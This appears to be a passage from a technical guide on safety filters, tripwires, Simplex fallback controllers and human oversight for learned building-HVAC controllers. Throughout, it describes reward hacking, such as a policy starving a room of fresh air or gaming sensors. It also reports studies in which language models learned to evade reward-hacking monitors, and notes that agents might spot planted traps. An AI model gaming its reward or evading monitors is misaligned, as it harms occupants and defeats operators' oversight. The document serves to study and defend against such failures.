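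Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs*, enforced air quality outside the learned policy in a simulated building with 70 to 150 people. At each step, their program calculates

minimum fresh air = G × N / (limit − outdoor level)

where N is the number of people and G is the carbon dioxide each one breathes out, here 0.01 litres a second. With a limit of 1,000 ppm and 400 ppm outdoors, 150 people need 2.5 cubic metres a second. The fan delivers this minimum or the policy's request, whichever is larger. Since the request is for total airflow, the damper also has to admit enough outdoor air, and a second part of the program sets its share.

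Over one simulated day, a learned controller with a fixed share of outdoor air used 2,762 kWh for cooling and kept carbon dioxide below 910 ppm during peak hours. Another version used the calculated minimum of outdoor air and brought in more when that reduced the cooling load. It used 2,609 kWh, or 5.5% less, and its carbon dioxide stayed close to the 1,000 ppm limit. The paper reports that this version had the lowest carbon dioxide level, but in the paper's own figures the level was slightly higher than with the fixed share.

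The experiment shows that the rule can be implemented, but it only weakly tests whether the rule prevents reward hacking. The reward scores only temperature, so saving fan energy would not have raised the policy's reward. The number of people comes from a preset profile, and if 200 arrive when the profile lists 150, the same airflow leaves the building at 1,200 ppm of CO2. Running the code printed in the paper can't resolve these questions, because its simulated temperature drifts to the setpoint whatever the policy does.

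*The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024), a benchmark for HVAC controllers, suggests calculating the minimum outdoor airflow from the number of people and the floor area, following the American ventilation standard ASHRAE 62.1. The damper then opens further whenever the measured airflow falls below this minimum. Measuring the airflow would reveal a stuck damper, which checking only the command would miss.

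Someone still has to set the minimum at the right level. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) describes a language-model controller that could set the outdoor-air damper as low as 5% of its range. In one recorded step, the model chose 5% to save heating energy because carbon dioxide was below 1,000 ppm and falling. It did not predict the carbon dioxide level at the new airflow, and its written reasoning ended with "We'll assume it's okay". If 5% delivered five litres a second to the meeting room, carbon dioxide would reach nearly 2,200 ppm within two hours, not much lower than with the damper shut.

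### Predicting the next reading

A temperature limit needs a model. Take a lighter version of the heated room, with C = 2 kWh per °C and R = 5 °C per kilowatt, and a filter that acts once an hour. For a heater power Q, it predicts

next temperature = T + (1 hour / C) × [Q − (T − T_out)/R]

It is 0 °C outside and the thermometer reads 20.1 °C, so the room is losing 4.02 kW. The policy proposes 1 kW, which would leave the room at 18.6 °C an hour later. To end the hour at 20 °C or above, the heater must supply at least 4.02 − 0.2 = 3.82 kW, where the 0.2 kW accounts for the room cooling by 0.1 °C. The filter therefore raises the command from 1 to about 3.8 kW. If the policy had proposed 5 kW, the filter would not have changed it.

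With several devices, projection looks for the permitted combination closest to the proposal, which means minimising

½‖u − u_proposed‖²

over all commands u whose predicted readings stay within the limits. The closest combination is not necessarily the cheapest. If two heaters share this room and the policy proposes 0.5 kW from each, projection raises both to 1.91 kW, even if one of them is a heat pump that delivers the same warmth for a third of the electricity.

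*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) introduced PROF, a method that builds projection into the policy itself. It was tested on a simulated 600 m² university space in Pittsburgh with radiant heating, where the policy set the supply water temperature every fifteen minutes. A linear model predicted the room temperature three hours ahead, with a typical error of 0.14 °C on test data. The projection replaced the proposed water temperatures with the nearest sequence that kept the predicted room temperature between 21.9 and 25.5 °C whenever people were present.

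The policy had first learned by imitating a conventional controller that started heating only when people arrived. With the projection in place, it preheated the room from the start, because no other plan met the morning limit.

During training, PROF also calculates how the projection will change each proposed action, so the network learns to account for the limit. Over three winter months, this version had a total heating demand of 33,271 in the paper's units, 4% less than the 34,687 needed by the best earlier learned controller, which had only a penalty for discomfort. A version that applied the projection but ignored it during training needed 36,068, or 4% more than the earlier controller. Each total is an average of five runs that varied by about 2,000, so the ranking is uncertain. Part of the saving between the two projected versions came from keeping the room cooler, which raised the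 predicted share of dissatisfied people from 9.2% to 9.7%. Evidence from real buildings is scarcer, but Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a similar projection kept an occupied house within its temperature band.

A filter can also protect the plant while the policy is still learning. In *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021) simulated a plant in Hengqin, China, that cools twelve buildings. When the electricity grid is short of power, the plant must stay below 60 MW for fifteen minutes. Their safety layer calculates the power that the proposed water flows would need and reduces the flows if the total is too high.

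| | Learned controller with a penalty | Learned controller with the safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst excess over the cap during training | More than 40 MW | None |
| Largest temperature deviation in the test | 1.18 °C | 0.93 °C |
| Average temperature deviation in the test | 0.80 °C | 0.85 °C |
| Peak power after the fifteen minutes | 104 MW | At most 96 MW |

Once trained, both controllers met the 60 MW cap, so for that limit the layer mattered mainly during training. It also limited the surge afterwards, when all twelve buildings needed extra cooling at once, although the buildings took longer to return to their normal temperatures. One formula in the paper needs correcting before reuse. As printed, it applies the power limit to the size of the correction instead of the corrected flow, so making no correction would satisfy it. The simulation presumably used the right version.

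### Looking more than one step ahead

A command can pass a one-step check and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a server room must not exceed 27 °C. The room warms by 1 °C every five minutes with the chiller off, and once stopped, the chiller must stay off for fifteen minutes. If the controller stops it at 26 °C, the room will be at 27 °C at the next step, which is allowed, but will reach 29 °C by the time the chiller can restart.

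A shield avoids this by working backwards from the limit before the plant runs. It marks every state above 27 °C as unsafe, then every state in which all available actions lead to an unsafe one, and repeats this until it finds no more. In this example, the shield forbids stopping the chiller above 24 °C. The resulting proof applies to the model, which must include every state and everything the weather and the occupants might do. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of zones. If a shield divides temperature into twenty steps, one zone has twenty states and eight zones have about 26 billion.

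A control barrier function uses a formula instead of a list. Let h be the distance from the limit, here T − 20. The filter requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

with α between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above and every command meets the condition, h can never become negative. With α = 1, this is the one-step check from the heated room. A smaller α slows the approach. At 22 °C, a proposed 1 kW would bring the room to 20.3 °C, which the one-step check allows. With α = 0.5, the room may lose only half of its 2 °C distance in an hour, so the filter raises the heater to 2.4 kW.

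Su and colleagues list barrier functions among the methods that only encourage a policy to respect a limit, whereas Wang describes them as hard filters. The descriptions probably differ because engineers use barrier functions in two ways. They can add a barrier term to the training objective, which discourages violations like any other penalty, or use the condition above to check each command as the plant runs.

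A predictive filter plans a sequence of commands. It accepts the policy's proposed command only if a plan starting with it stays within every limit and ends in a state that a simple backup controller can hold. Otherwise, it changes the proposed command as little as needed to make such a plan possible. It plans again at the next step.

Suppose the heater in the lighter room can supply at most 5 kW, and the forecast is for three hours at −10 °C, when holding 20 °C would take 6 kW. To stay above 20 °C, the room has to be at about 21.9 °C when the cold arrives, and warming it from 20.1 °C takes five hours at full power. The filter therefore has to look eight hours ahead. If it looks only one hour ahead, it does nothing until the cold arrives, and the room falls to 18.7 °C. PROF had this problem on cold mornings, when three hours of full heating could not bring the space back into its band. Chen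 and colleagues suggest planning further ahead, which takes more computing and relies more on the weather forecast.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the ideal for these methods. A perfect filter uses the exact set of states from which some sequence of commands can keep the plant safe indefinitely. It intervenes only if a command would immediately take the plant out of that set. Such a filter never blocks the best safe policy, because that policy keeps the plant within the set. Real filters have to approximate the set, and a conservative approximation also blocks some harmless commands.

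An engineer can also try to prove before installation that a policy needs no correction. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* does this for one of its two controllers by bounding how much the network's output can change when its inputs change. The paper reports that the controller passed with a margin of 2.003 °C. In simulation, the controller reduced comfort violations by 67% compared with rule-based control but did not eliminate them, so the proof can't mean that the rooms always stayed comfortable.

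### Wrong readings, wrong variables and wrong models

Suppose the thermometer in the lighter room reads 1 °C too high. The true temperature is 19.1 °C, but the filter receives 20.1 °C and sends 3.82 kW as before. The room loses 3.82 kW at 19.1 °C, so it stays at that temperature. The reading stays at 20.1 °C, and the filter logs no violation. The only sign of the error is that the reading is always 0.1 °C above the filter's prediction of 20.0 °C.

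A second thermometer helps if the filter acts on the lower reading, because the filter then warms the room to a true 20 °C even if the first one reads too high. But if the second thermometer reads 1 °C too low, the filter holds the room at 21 °C and uses 5% more heat. The sensors also have to fail independently. Two thermometers on the same sunny wall will both read too high.

Even with perfect sensors, the limit may apply to something other than what people care about. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bedroom in a Swiss research building. The grid operator sometimes asks for 30% less heating energy than usual over several hours. During that period, a filter divides the remaining energy allowance by the remaining time and lets the policy exceed that average only by a tolerance that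 shrinks towards the end of the period. The filter needs no thermal model because it calculates energy use from the valve commands.

| One simulated month | No grid requests | Requests, no filter | Requests and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort (degree-hours) | 75.6 | 100.6 | 103.6 |
| Energy (kWh) | 68.0 | 63.7 | 69.0 |
| Cost (Swiss francs) | 21.4 | 18.1 | 19.4 |

The policy alone missed some requests. With the filter it met them all, but energy use rose by 8%, cost by 7% and discomfort by 3%. According to the abstract, the filtered controller did better on energy and cost than the learned controller alone, but in the monthly figures it did worse than the version of the learned controller that handled the same requests. The filter worked as designed, and the room was less comfortable than it would have been without any requests. A temperature limit that takes priority over the energy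 limit would protect the person in the bedroom, but the building would then miss some requests. Jüni and colleagues say that such requests may be inappropriate in extreme weather.

A wrong model causes a similar failure. If the lighter room's true resistance is 4 instead of 5, the filter's 3.82 kW lets the temperature fall to 19.5 °C in an hour. The temperature then stays there, because the filter reacts to each low reading but keeps underestimating the heat loss. Setting the filter's limit at 20.5 °C would hold the true temperature at 20 °C. In a room where the model is right, this 0.5 °C margin uses 2.5% more heat than necessary.

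The margin should be based on the model's error on data not used to fit it. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted a model of their simulated house to two weeks of operation. Its typical error was 0.14 °C over those two weeks and 0.25 °C over the next two, even though both periods were in the same heating season. A margin based on the first figure would have been little more than half as large as needed.

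If engineers can prove a maximum model error, the margin guarantees that the limits hold in the physical model used for the proof. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues controlled solar inverters on a simulated electricity network for which such a bound exists. Their filter kept every voltage within limits for 604,800 steps, even though the neural network started with random weights. Engineers can seldom prove such a bound for buildings, because people open windows and move furniture. *Q-DASC* (2026) assumes that building models are wrong in particular operating conditions. It proposes testing the model to find those conditions, correcting it there and only then applying the projection. This requires measurements from the real plant, including under rare conditions.

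### When no command is permitted

Sometimes every available command breaks a limit. If the lighter room's heater can supply only 3 kW, no command keeps it at 20 °C, and a program that insists on the limit returns no answer. The usual remedy is slack, which permits a violation but penalises it heavily. The filter then minimises

½‖u − u_proposed‖² + ρ × (predicted violation)

If ρ is large enough, the filter respects the limit whenever possible and otherwise keeps the violation close to the minimum. Here it would run the heater at 3 kW, and the room would end the hour at 19.6 °C. Liebeskind and colleagues needed slack even in the version of their planning controller with strict comfort bounds, because some tests start outside those bounds. That version used 7% more energy than the version with the largest ordinary comfort weight.

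With slack, the filter always returns a command, even when that command breaks a limit, so nobody notices the violation unless the program records it. When limits conflict, the sizes of the penalties determine which one is broken. They set how many kilowatts over a power limit count as much as one degree of cold, just as a reward does. Ranking the limits explicitly with the people who run the plant is safer.

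Someone should check in advance whether a plant can meet all its limits at once. For the district cooling plant, Yu and colleagues tried power caps between 30 and 80 MW. The safety layer could not meet caps below 45 MW, because the pipes to the buildings need a minimum flow of water. The average temperature also left the comfort range at those caps, so an operator who had promised one to the grid would have broken both the promise and the comfort limit.

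### Policies that depend on the filter

When the reward penalizes energy use and gives no credit for comfort beyond the limit, the best permitted policy runs at or near the limit. PROF settled at the lower edge of its temperature band, the district cooling controller ran just under its power cap, and the ventilation controller held carbon dioxide at 1,000 ppm. A limit chosen as an emergency boundary can become the building's normal condition without any malfunction. An owner who would be unhappy with 20 °C all winter should set a higher limit and pay for the extra heat.

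A policy can also get stuck at the limit during training. If the network proposes a forbidden command, a small change in the proposal may leave the projected command unchanged, so training gets no signal to move the proposal back inside the limit. Chen and colleagues provide that signal by adding a penalty on the distance between the proposal and the projected command, though the designer must then choose the penalty's weight.

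The same penalty matters for a policy trained with an ordinary filter in the loop. The policy's reward depends on the command the filter sends, whatever the policy proposed. In the lighter room, proposals of 1 kW and 3.82 kW lead to the same temperature and the same score, so the score doesn't teach the policy that 1 kW is too little. If somebody later switches the filter off, the room falls to 18.6 °C within an hour.

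Wang measures this dependence by recording the predicted violation before and after correction, and by repeating the test with one protective layer switched off. For a conventional rule-based controller in simulated buildings, correction reduced the average violation from 0.74 to 0.30. Reporting only the second figure would credit the controller with a reduction made by the filter.

The learned policies' commands passed first through a barrier-function filter and then through the guard that kept them close to recorded operation. For all six policies, the predicted violation was higher after both layers than before. For the paper's main method, a small policy built around a simulated quantum circuit, it rose from 0.04 to 0.31, about the same as for the corrected rule-based controller. This is probably because the guard acts last and nothing checks its output against the temperature limit.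 Whatever the reason, an engineer who stacks several filters should check the final command against the limit that matters most.

Wang also used the Lagrangian method to train policies under a limit on the average correction, which made them less dependent on the filter. For an ordinary neural network, the total correction fell from 0.59 to 0.23, but the average comfort error rose from 0.10 to 0.24 °C. For the quantum policy, the correction fell from 0.33 to 0.26 and comfort barely changed. Its average energy use rose by 9%. Wang reports that this narrowly missed statistical significance, but the increase is probably real.

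### Hacking inside the permitted region

A policy can still hack its reward using commands that break no limit. Suppose the filter makes an air handler bring in at least 500 litres of outdoor air a second for ten rooms, and the policy also controls the damper in each room. The policy can shut the damper in a full meeting room and send the air to rooms that are cheaper to heat. The total outdoor airflow still meets the minimum and every room's temperature reading stays within its allowed range, but the air in the meeting room goes stale.

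A minimum fresh-air flow for each room would close this loophole, but the engineer has to notice it first. The building would then need a flow sensor in every room, and it would heat fresh air for empty rooms unless it could also count people.

Like the penalty for departing from a trusted policy, Wang's guard works without a list of loopholes, though it would protect the meeting room only if it also took occupancy into account. The guard can also be so restrictive that the policy has no effect. In one of Wang's three test buildings, every controller behaved in exactly the same way under the guard, so a learned policy could not have saved any energy there.

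## Setting tripwires and a fallback controller

A tripwire can take control away from the policy and hand the plant to the fallback controller, usually the conventional rules that previously ran the building. A safety filter only corrects individual commands, so the policy stays in control even if every command needs correcting for a week.

### Two meanings of the word

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, uses "trip wires" to mean weaknesses that designers plant in a system. The agent could exploit them, but should not if its goal is right. Software monitors the weaknesses and, if the agent exploits one, alerts the designers and stops the agent.

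In plant engineering, a tripwire is an interlock or alarm that ends automatic control when a reading passes a limit. *MIL-HDBK-1003/3*, a US military design handbook, describes one called a freezestat, which protects the water coils in an air handler. If the air gets too cold at any point along its sensing element, the freezestat stops the supply fan, returns the other components to their fail-safe positions and raises an alarm. Normal operation resumes only after someone has corrected the cause and reset the device by hand.

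For a building controller, a planted weakness is most useful in simulation, where it shows how thoroughly training searches for loopholes. Suppose the engineer adds a calibration setting to the simulated room with R = 5, and the policy can use it to raise the thermometer reading by 1 °C. The true temperature can then fall to 19 °C while the reading stays at 20 °C, which saves 0.2 kW of the 4.0 kW heating load. If the finished policy uses the setting, training can find a loophole worth 5% of the energy, so the engineer should expect it to find the shut damper, which saves twelve times as much. Because that policy has learned to cheat, the engineer has to remove the setting and train a new policy for the building.

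The same trap reveals little in the real plant, because a policy that has stopped learning won't discover it. Amodei and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trap and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. This is unlikely with a small network that turns sensor readings into setpoints.

An interlock responds to harm whatever the cause. Reward hacking, a stuck valve or a simulator error can each make a room cold enough to trip it, so someone needs to investigate a trip to find the cause.

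### Signals for a building

A tripwire's signal should be independent of the reward. If the tripwire uses the same thermometer as the comfort term, a reading that is 1 °C too high puts the same error in both.

Engineers can borrow tripwires from existing fault detection rules. ASHRAE (2021), the American society that publishes heating and ventilation standards, lists rules for checking whether an air handler's readings are physically consistent. For example, the temperature of mixed air must lie between the temperatures of the two streams that form it, allowing for sensor error. ASHRAE wrote the rules to find broken sensors and stuck valves, but they work the same way under any controller.

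The table suggests four signals for the hacks in earlier examples.

| Signal | Condition | Hack it could reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and damper position | Above 1,000 ppm with the damper below its minimum | Shutting out fresh air | Drifting carbon dioxide sensor |
| Neighbouring thermometers | More than 1.4 °C apart | Heating only the air near the sensor in the reward | Sun on one sensor |
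| Setpoint reversals | More than seven an hour | Swings timed to miss the power readings | Badly tuned loop |
| Energy use | Below the physical minimum | False temperature readings or missing fresh air | Faulty meter |

A tripwire that checks both carbon dioxide and damper position distinguishes reward hacking from overcrowding. If the meeting room reaches 1,200 ppm with its damper fully open, it has too many people in it, and a different controller would not help.

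The limit of seven reversals comes from ASHRAE's rule for air handlers, which flags a unit that changes operating state, such as from heating to cooling with outdoor air, more than seven times in an hour. The chiller in the earlier example ran for ten minutes and stopped for five, and its setpoint reversed eight times an hour, just enough to trip the alarm. A twenty-minute cycle would reverse the setpoint only six times an hour and would not trip it.

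For the energy check, the engineer has to calculate how much heat the room needs. Holding the meeting room at 20 °C with proper ventilation takes 6.4 kW when it is freezing outside. Ten people give off about 1 kW, so the heater has to supply at least 5.4 kW. With the damper shut, it needs only 3.0 kW. If the meter shows 3.0 kW while the thermometer reads 20 °C, either an instrument is wrong or the fresh air is missing. The check should average over several hours, because a room that stores 4 kWh per degree releases 1 kW by cooling a quarter of a degree in an hour. The engineer also has to allow for sunshine and, with a heat pump, for its efficiency.

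*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) proposes a similar tripwire for AI systems in general, which deactivates a system that scores much higher than expected. In a building, an unexpectedly low energy bill may mean that the controller is good. The tripwire's threshold therefore has to come from physics, because a comparison with last year's bill would only show that something had changed.

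### Thresholds and false alarms

A threshold has to be wide enough that ordinary variation doesn't trip it. If two thermometers have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.42 °C. That difference exceeds 1.4 °C by chance about 0.1% of the time, which is the basis for the figure in the table. Real rooms also have steady differences between sensors, so the engineer should first measure the variation under the old controller.

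Published defaults can be too wide for this purpose. One ASHRAE rule calculates the share of outdoor air in the supply as

(mixed − return) / (outdoor − return)

using the three air temperatures, and raises a fault if the result differs from the required minimum by more than 30 percentage points. Suppose the minimum is 20%. A completely shut damper gives 0%, a difference of only 20 points, so the rule never reports it.

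Tightening the threshold won't fix this on its own, because the rules allow a 3 °C error in the mixed-air temperature. With return air at 21 °C and outdoor air at 0 °C, that error changes the calculated outdoor-air share by 14 percentage points. When the two temperatures differ by only 6 °C, the smallest difference at which the rule applies, it changes the share by 50 points. An airflow meter avoids the problem, and ASHRAE (2024) lets designers use one where the unit has it. The guideline states that its defaults are set to limit false alarms, even though this means missing some real faults, because operators who get too many false alarms stop responding.

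The number of false alarms grows quickly with the number of tripwires. A check every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 24 tripwires give

288 × 24 × 0.001 = 6.9

false alarms a day.

The usual remedy is to fire the alarm only after the signal has stayed above the threshold for κ consecutive readings. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a study of alarms for business processes, states this rule formally and has the designer tune κ and the threshold together. With κ = 3 and independent readings, the chance of a false alarm per check falls to one in a billion, and the 24 tripwires would produce about one false alarm every 400 years.

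Real readings are not independent, since sun that warms a sensor at noon is still warming it five minutes later. Suppose that after one false reading there is an even chance that the next is also false. The 6.9 false readings a day would then fall into about 3.5 episodes, a quarter of which would last three readings or more. That leaves about 0.9 false alarms a day, which is a useful reduction but still far more than one every 400 years.

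Delaying alarms on hospital monitors has a similarly modest effect. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that in one intensive care unit, a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%. If successive readings had been independent, delays that long would have removed almost all the false alarms.

Stricter rules also miss more real events. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) tested a monitor that checked 20 connections in a simulated network over 151 overlapping time windows. A single test would exceed the threshold by chance only 1% of the time, but the monitor still raised a false alarm in 90% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Raising the threshold and requiring a longer sequence cut this to 10%, but the strictest rule missed 18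 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

The delay must also fit the speed of the plant:

threshold ≤ limit − fastest rise × (time to trip + time for the fallback to act)

In the earlier server room, the limit is 27 °C and the air warms by 1 °C every five minutes with the chiller off. The temperature can cross the threshold just after a check, so three readings take up to fifteen minutes. If the fallback then needs five minutes to get the chiller cooling, the threshold can be no higher than 23 °C. ASHRAE's default delay of thirty minutes would require a threshold of 20 °C, which many server rooms exceed in normal operation. The long delay suits a fault that wastes energy for weeks, but a freezestat should trip immediately because a frozen coil can burst.

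### What a trip should do

The response to a tripwire should depend on how much harm a delay or a false trip would do. A message to the operator is enough when two thermometers disagree, but the system should switch to the fallback controller immediately if a server room is approaching its temperature limit.

If each false trip switches the policy off until the next morning, 0.9 false trips a day will keep it off about a third of the time. A 9% energy saving would shrink to about 6%. The engineer can avoid much of this loss by letting only the few most serious tripwires switch to the fallback controller, while the rest raise alarms.

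People may also stop trusting the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive when it is about to hit the ground. During its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers ranked preventing collisions as their third requirement, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. False alarms matter less with lift doors, because a door reopening for no reason is a small nuisance compared with one closing on somebody.

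### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the general pattern for switching between a complex controller and a simple one. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast, but nobody has been able to prove that it always works. The other is slow and proven correct. A small, proven checker allows the fast program to reorder the list but not change its contents, then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

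In a physical plant, often no one can tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution accepts a command as long as the plant stays in a condition from which the simple controller can keep it stable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and says that the hardest part is deciding when to switch controllers.

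The decision depends on the distinction *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) draws between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it breaks no limit now, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. The server room at 25 °C is admissible whether or not the chiller is running, but it is not recoverable if the policy has just stopped the chiller, because the chiller then has to stay off for fifteen minutes.

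The switch also needs a margin for warming between checks. Once the fifteen minutes are over, the fallback can restart the chiller from any temperature up to 27 °C. Because the room can warm by 1 °C before the next check, the switch must happen by 26 °C, or earlier if the chiller takes time to start cooling.

The fallback therefore limits what the policy may do. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that a Simplex system can let its main controller operate only within the region from which its safe controller can provably recover. They enlarge that region for a mobile robot by switching among several safe controllers. A building could similarly have one fallback for ordinary weather and another that starts every available chiller in a heatwave.

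The fallback does not have to save energy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex doesn't require the two controllers to do the job equally well. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its backup controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which engineers had used for more than 25 years, and the newer controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions the backup can handle.

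A building's old control rules have a similar record but rarely a proof of safety. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace a proof made in advance. In a building, the architecture would work much like a predictive filter with the old rules as its backup controller, and would depend on the building model in the same way.

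Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple controller. The fallback should therefore run on the building's own control hardware. Hobbs and colleagues describe checking for a "heartbeat", a regular signal that each component sends while it works. If the policy's heartbeat stops, the fallback should take over even if no temperature has passed a limit.

### Handing over smoothly

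A badly prepared fallback can disturb the plant as soon as it takes control. Suppose its setpoint is 20 °C and the policy has held the R = 5 room at 19.5 °C for ten hours. A PI controller running in the background has been adding up that half-degree error. If it adds 1 kW for each degree-hour, it takes over with an extra 5 kW unrelated to the room's heat demand, and the heater jumps to a high power.

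To prevent this, the software resets the accumulated term at the moment of the switch:

accumulated term = last command − gain × error

The room was using 3.9 kW. With a gain of 2 kW per degree, the term becomes 3.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.9 kW. The fallback's first command is then 2.9 + 1.0 = 3.9 kW, the same as the policy's last one, and the power rises gradually from there. The fallback also needs a record of which machines are running and when they started, or it may stop a chiller that has only just come on.

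The fallback should immediately correct the command that caused the trip, even if the change is abrupt. For example, if the policy has shut the damper in a full meeting room, the fallback should open it to the required minimum at once.

### Switching back

Hobbs and colleagues call a switch unlatched if the main controller resumes control as soon as the trip condition clears, and latched if the backup stays in control until a separate release condition is met. An unlatched switch can alternate rapidly between the controllers, which wears out equipment. Using different conditions for starting and stopping reduces this switching. For one type of zone fan, ASHRAE (2024) requires a shortage of ventilation air to last one minute before the fan starts. The fan stops only after the supply has exceeded the requirement by 10%, or the requirement has been zero, for three minutes.

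This remedy does not stop a policy that hacks its reward. If the fallback opens the damper and the air clears, the policy will shut the damper again when it automatically regains control. A trip that suggests reward hacking should therefore latch, keeping the fallback in control until someone resets it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original Simplex design was stricter, leaving the simple controller in control forever after a switch, and that there had been relatively little work on switching back.

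For a building, a reasonable rule is that a named person responsible for the plant re-enables the policy after finding and recording the cause. Neither the policy itself nor a timer should be able to re-enable it. If the cause was reward hacking, the policy needs a new constraint or new training before it runs again. Waiting for normal readings is not enough, because the same policy will do the same thing in the same conditions. Any operator on duty should be able to switch the policy off without having to justify it.

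The reset procedure also has to work in the conditions that caused the trip. *Freeze Protection Thermostat Logic*, a specification on an engineering forum, describes units that must run their fan before they can heat. On a cold day, the freezestat trips again before any heat arrives, so the unit cannot restart. The specification adds a button that bypasses the freezestat for at most ten minutes. Because the button is on the unit, an operator has to be there during the restart.

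### Keeping tripwires out of the reward

Tripwires should stay out of the reward for the same reason as the measures used in testing. A policy that loses reward for every trip learns to avoid setting off the alarm, which it can often do without preventing the harm. If only half the rooms have carbon dioxide sensors, the policy can stop the alarms by diverting fresh air to those rooms from the others.

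Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, kept tripwires separate from the reward when they trained language models to follow instructions. Their tripwires were trap instructions that invited a known shortcut. One asked for a blog title inside double angle brackets, where a simple checker would accept any text. A model that merely copied the word "title" had taken the shortcut. The software recorded these cases but never used them in the reward or told the model about them.

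When the team added a separate check to the reward for whether each answer met the intent of the request, the share of traps that the model triggered fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. Training had never used the traps, so the drop is unlikely to come from the model learning to evade them. The result covers only language models and four known types of shortcut, so it illustrates the design but does not show that it would work in buildings.

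Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the opposite design, again with a language model, by penalising the model each time a monitor detected a hack. The model often learned to evade the monitor, and the monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Some better-designed monitors did reduce hacking, so a penalty can be worth using, but the engineer then needs a different signal for the tripwire.

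A tripwire can also affect the reward by accident. Suppose a policy learns in the plant and each trip ends the day's scoring. Holding the R = 5 room at 20 °C scores −4.0 an hour, so a trip at noon avoids twelve hours of penalties and raises the day's total by 48 points. Training would then encourage the policy to trip the alarm. In simulation, the software can record the trip and let the run continue. In a live plant, the training program should not treat a trip as the end of the run.

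### What tripwires miss

Harm can build up even when no threshold is crossed. A policy that starts and stops a chiller three times an hour makes six reversals, which is within the limit of seven. If the old rules started and stopped it once an hour, the chiller now cycles three times as often. A second tripwire on the weekly total of cycles would catch this. Averaging over longer periods also reveals small temperature differences that noise hides in single readings, although it cannot remove a constant calibration error.

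Designers can only set tripwires for quantities they think of. The energy check catches more kinds of hack than most tripwires because any implausibly large energy saving will trigger it, whatever the mechanism, but it will miss a hack that saves 3% in a way that causes draughts or noise.

The fallback itself may fail when it takes over, because its good record comes from conditions it produced itself, and a learned policy can leave the building in different ones. Suppose the old rules never let the R = 5 room fall below 15.6 °C at night, and start a 10 kW heater at 4.15 am to reach 20 °C by 7 am. If the policy has let the room cool to 14 °C before the fallback takes over, the same schedule doesn't reach 20 °C until about 7.55 am. An engineer can find such cases by saving a few hundred states from the policy's simulated year, especially from its worst hours, and starting the fallback from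 each one.

A physical fault can make both controllers ineffective. If the damper has jammed, the fallback's command to open it does nothing. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extended Simplex to cover some physical failures by adding a monitor for unexpected plant behaviour and a fallback that tolerates certain faults. But no software can open a jammed damper, so the alarm for that trip has to reach someone who can repair it.

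## What human operators can and cannot catch

A facility manager can notice harm that no tripwire covers, such as a draught across one desk or a chiller that sounds wrong, but only if they check the right thing in time. People can approve every command before it reaches the equipment, watch the plant and override the policy, read the logs afterwards, or judge the policy's behaviour while it is still training.

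| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time to act | Hacks the person could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every command | Proposed setpoints and current readings | Until the next decision, often five minutes | A command that is plainly wrong by itself, such as shutting the damper in a full room |
| Supervising with an override | Live readings, trends and alarms | Minutes in a server room, hours in an office | Anything that visibly moves a displayed reading |
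| Reviewing logs | Days or weeks of readings and commands | No deadline, but the harm has already happened | Slow patterns, such as extra chiller cycles or a room that is always cold |
| Judging behaviour during training | Simulated actions or whole simulated days | No deadline, because a simulation can wait | Loopholes that the policy has found so far |

### Approving every command

A policy that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 2.4 hours. Luo and colleagues' controller chose twelve values at each decision, which at five-minute intervals would be 3,456 values a day. Reviewing them all in 2.4 hours would leave 2.5 seconds for each, while spending 30 seconds on each would take 28.8 hours.

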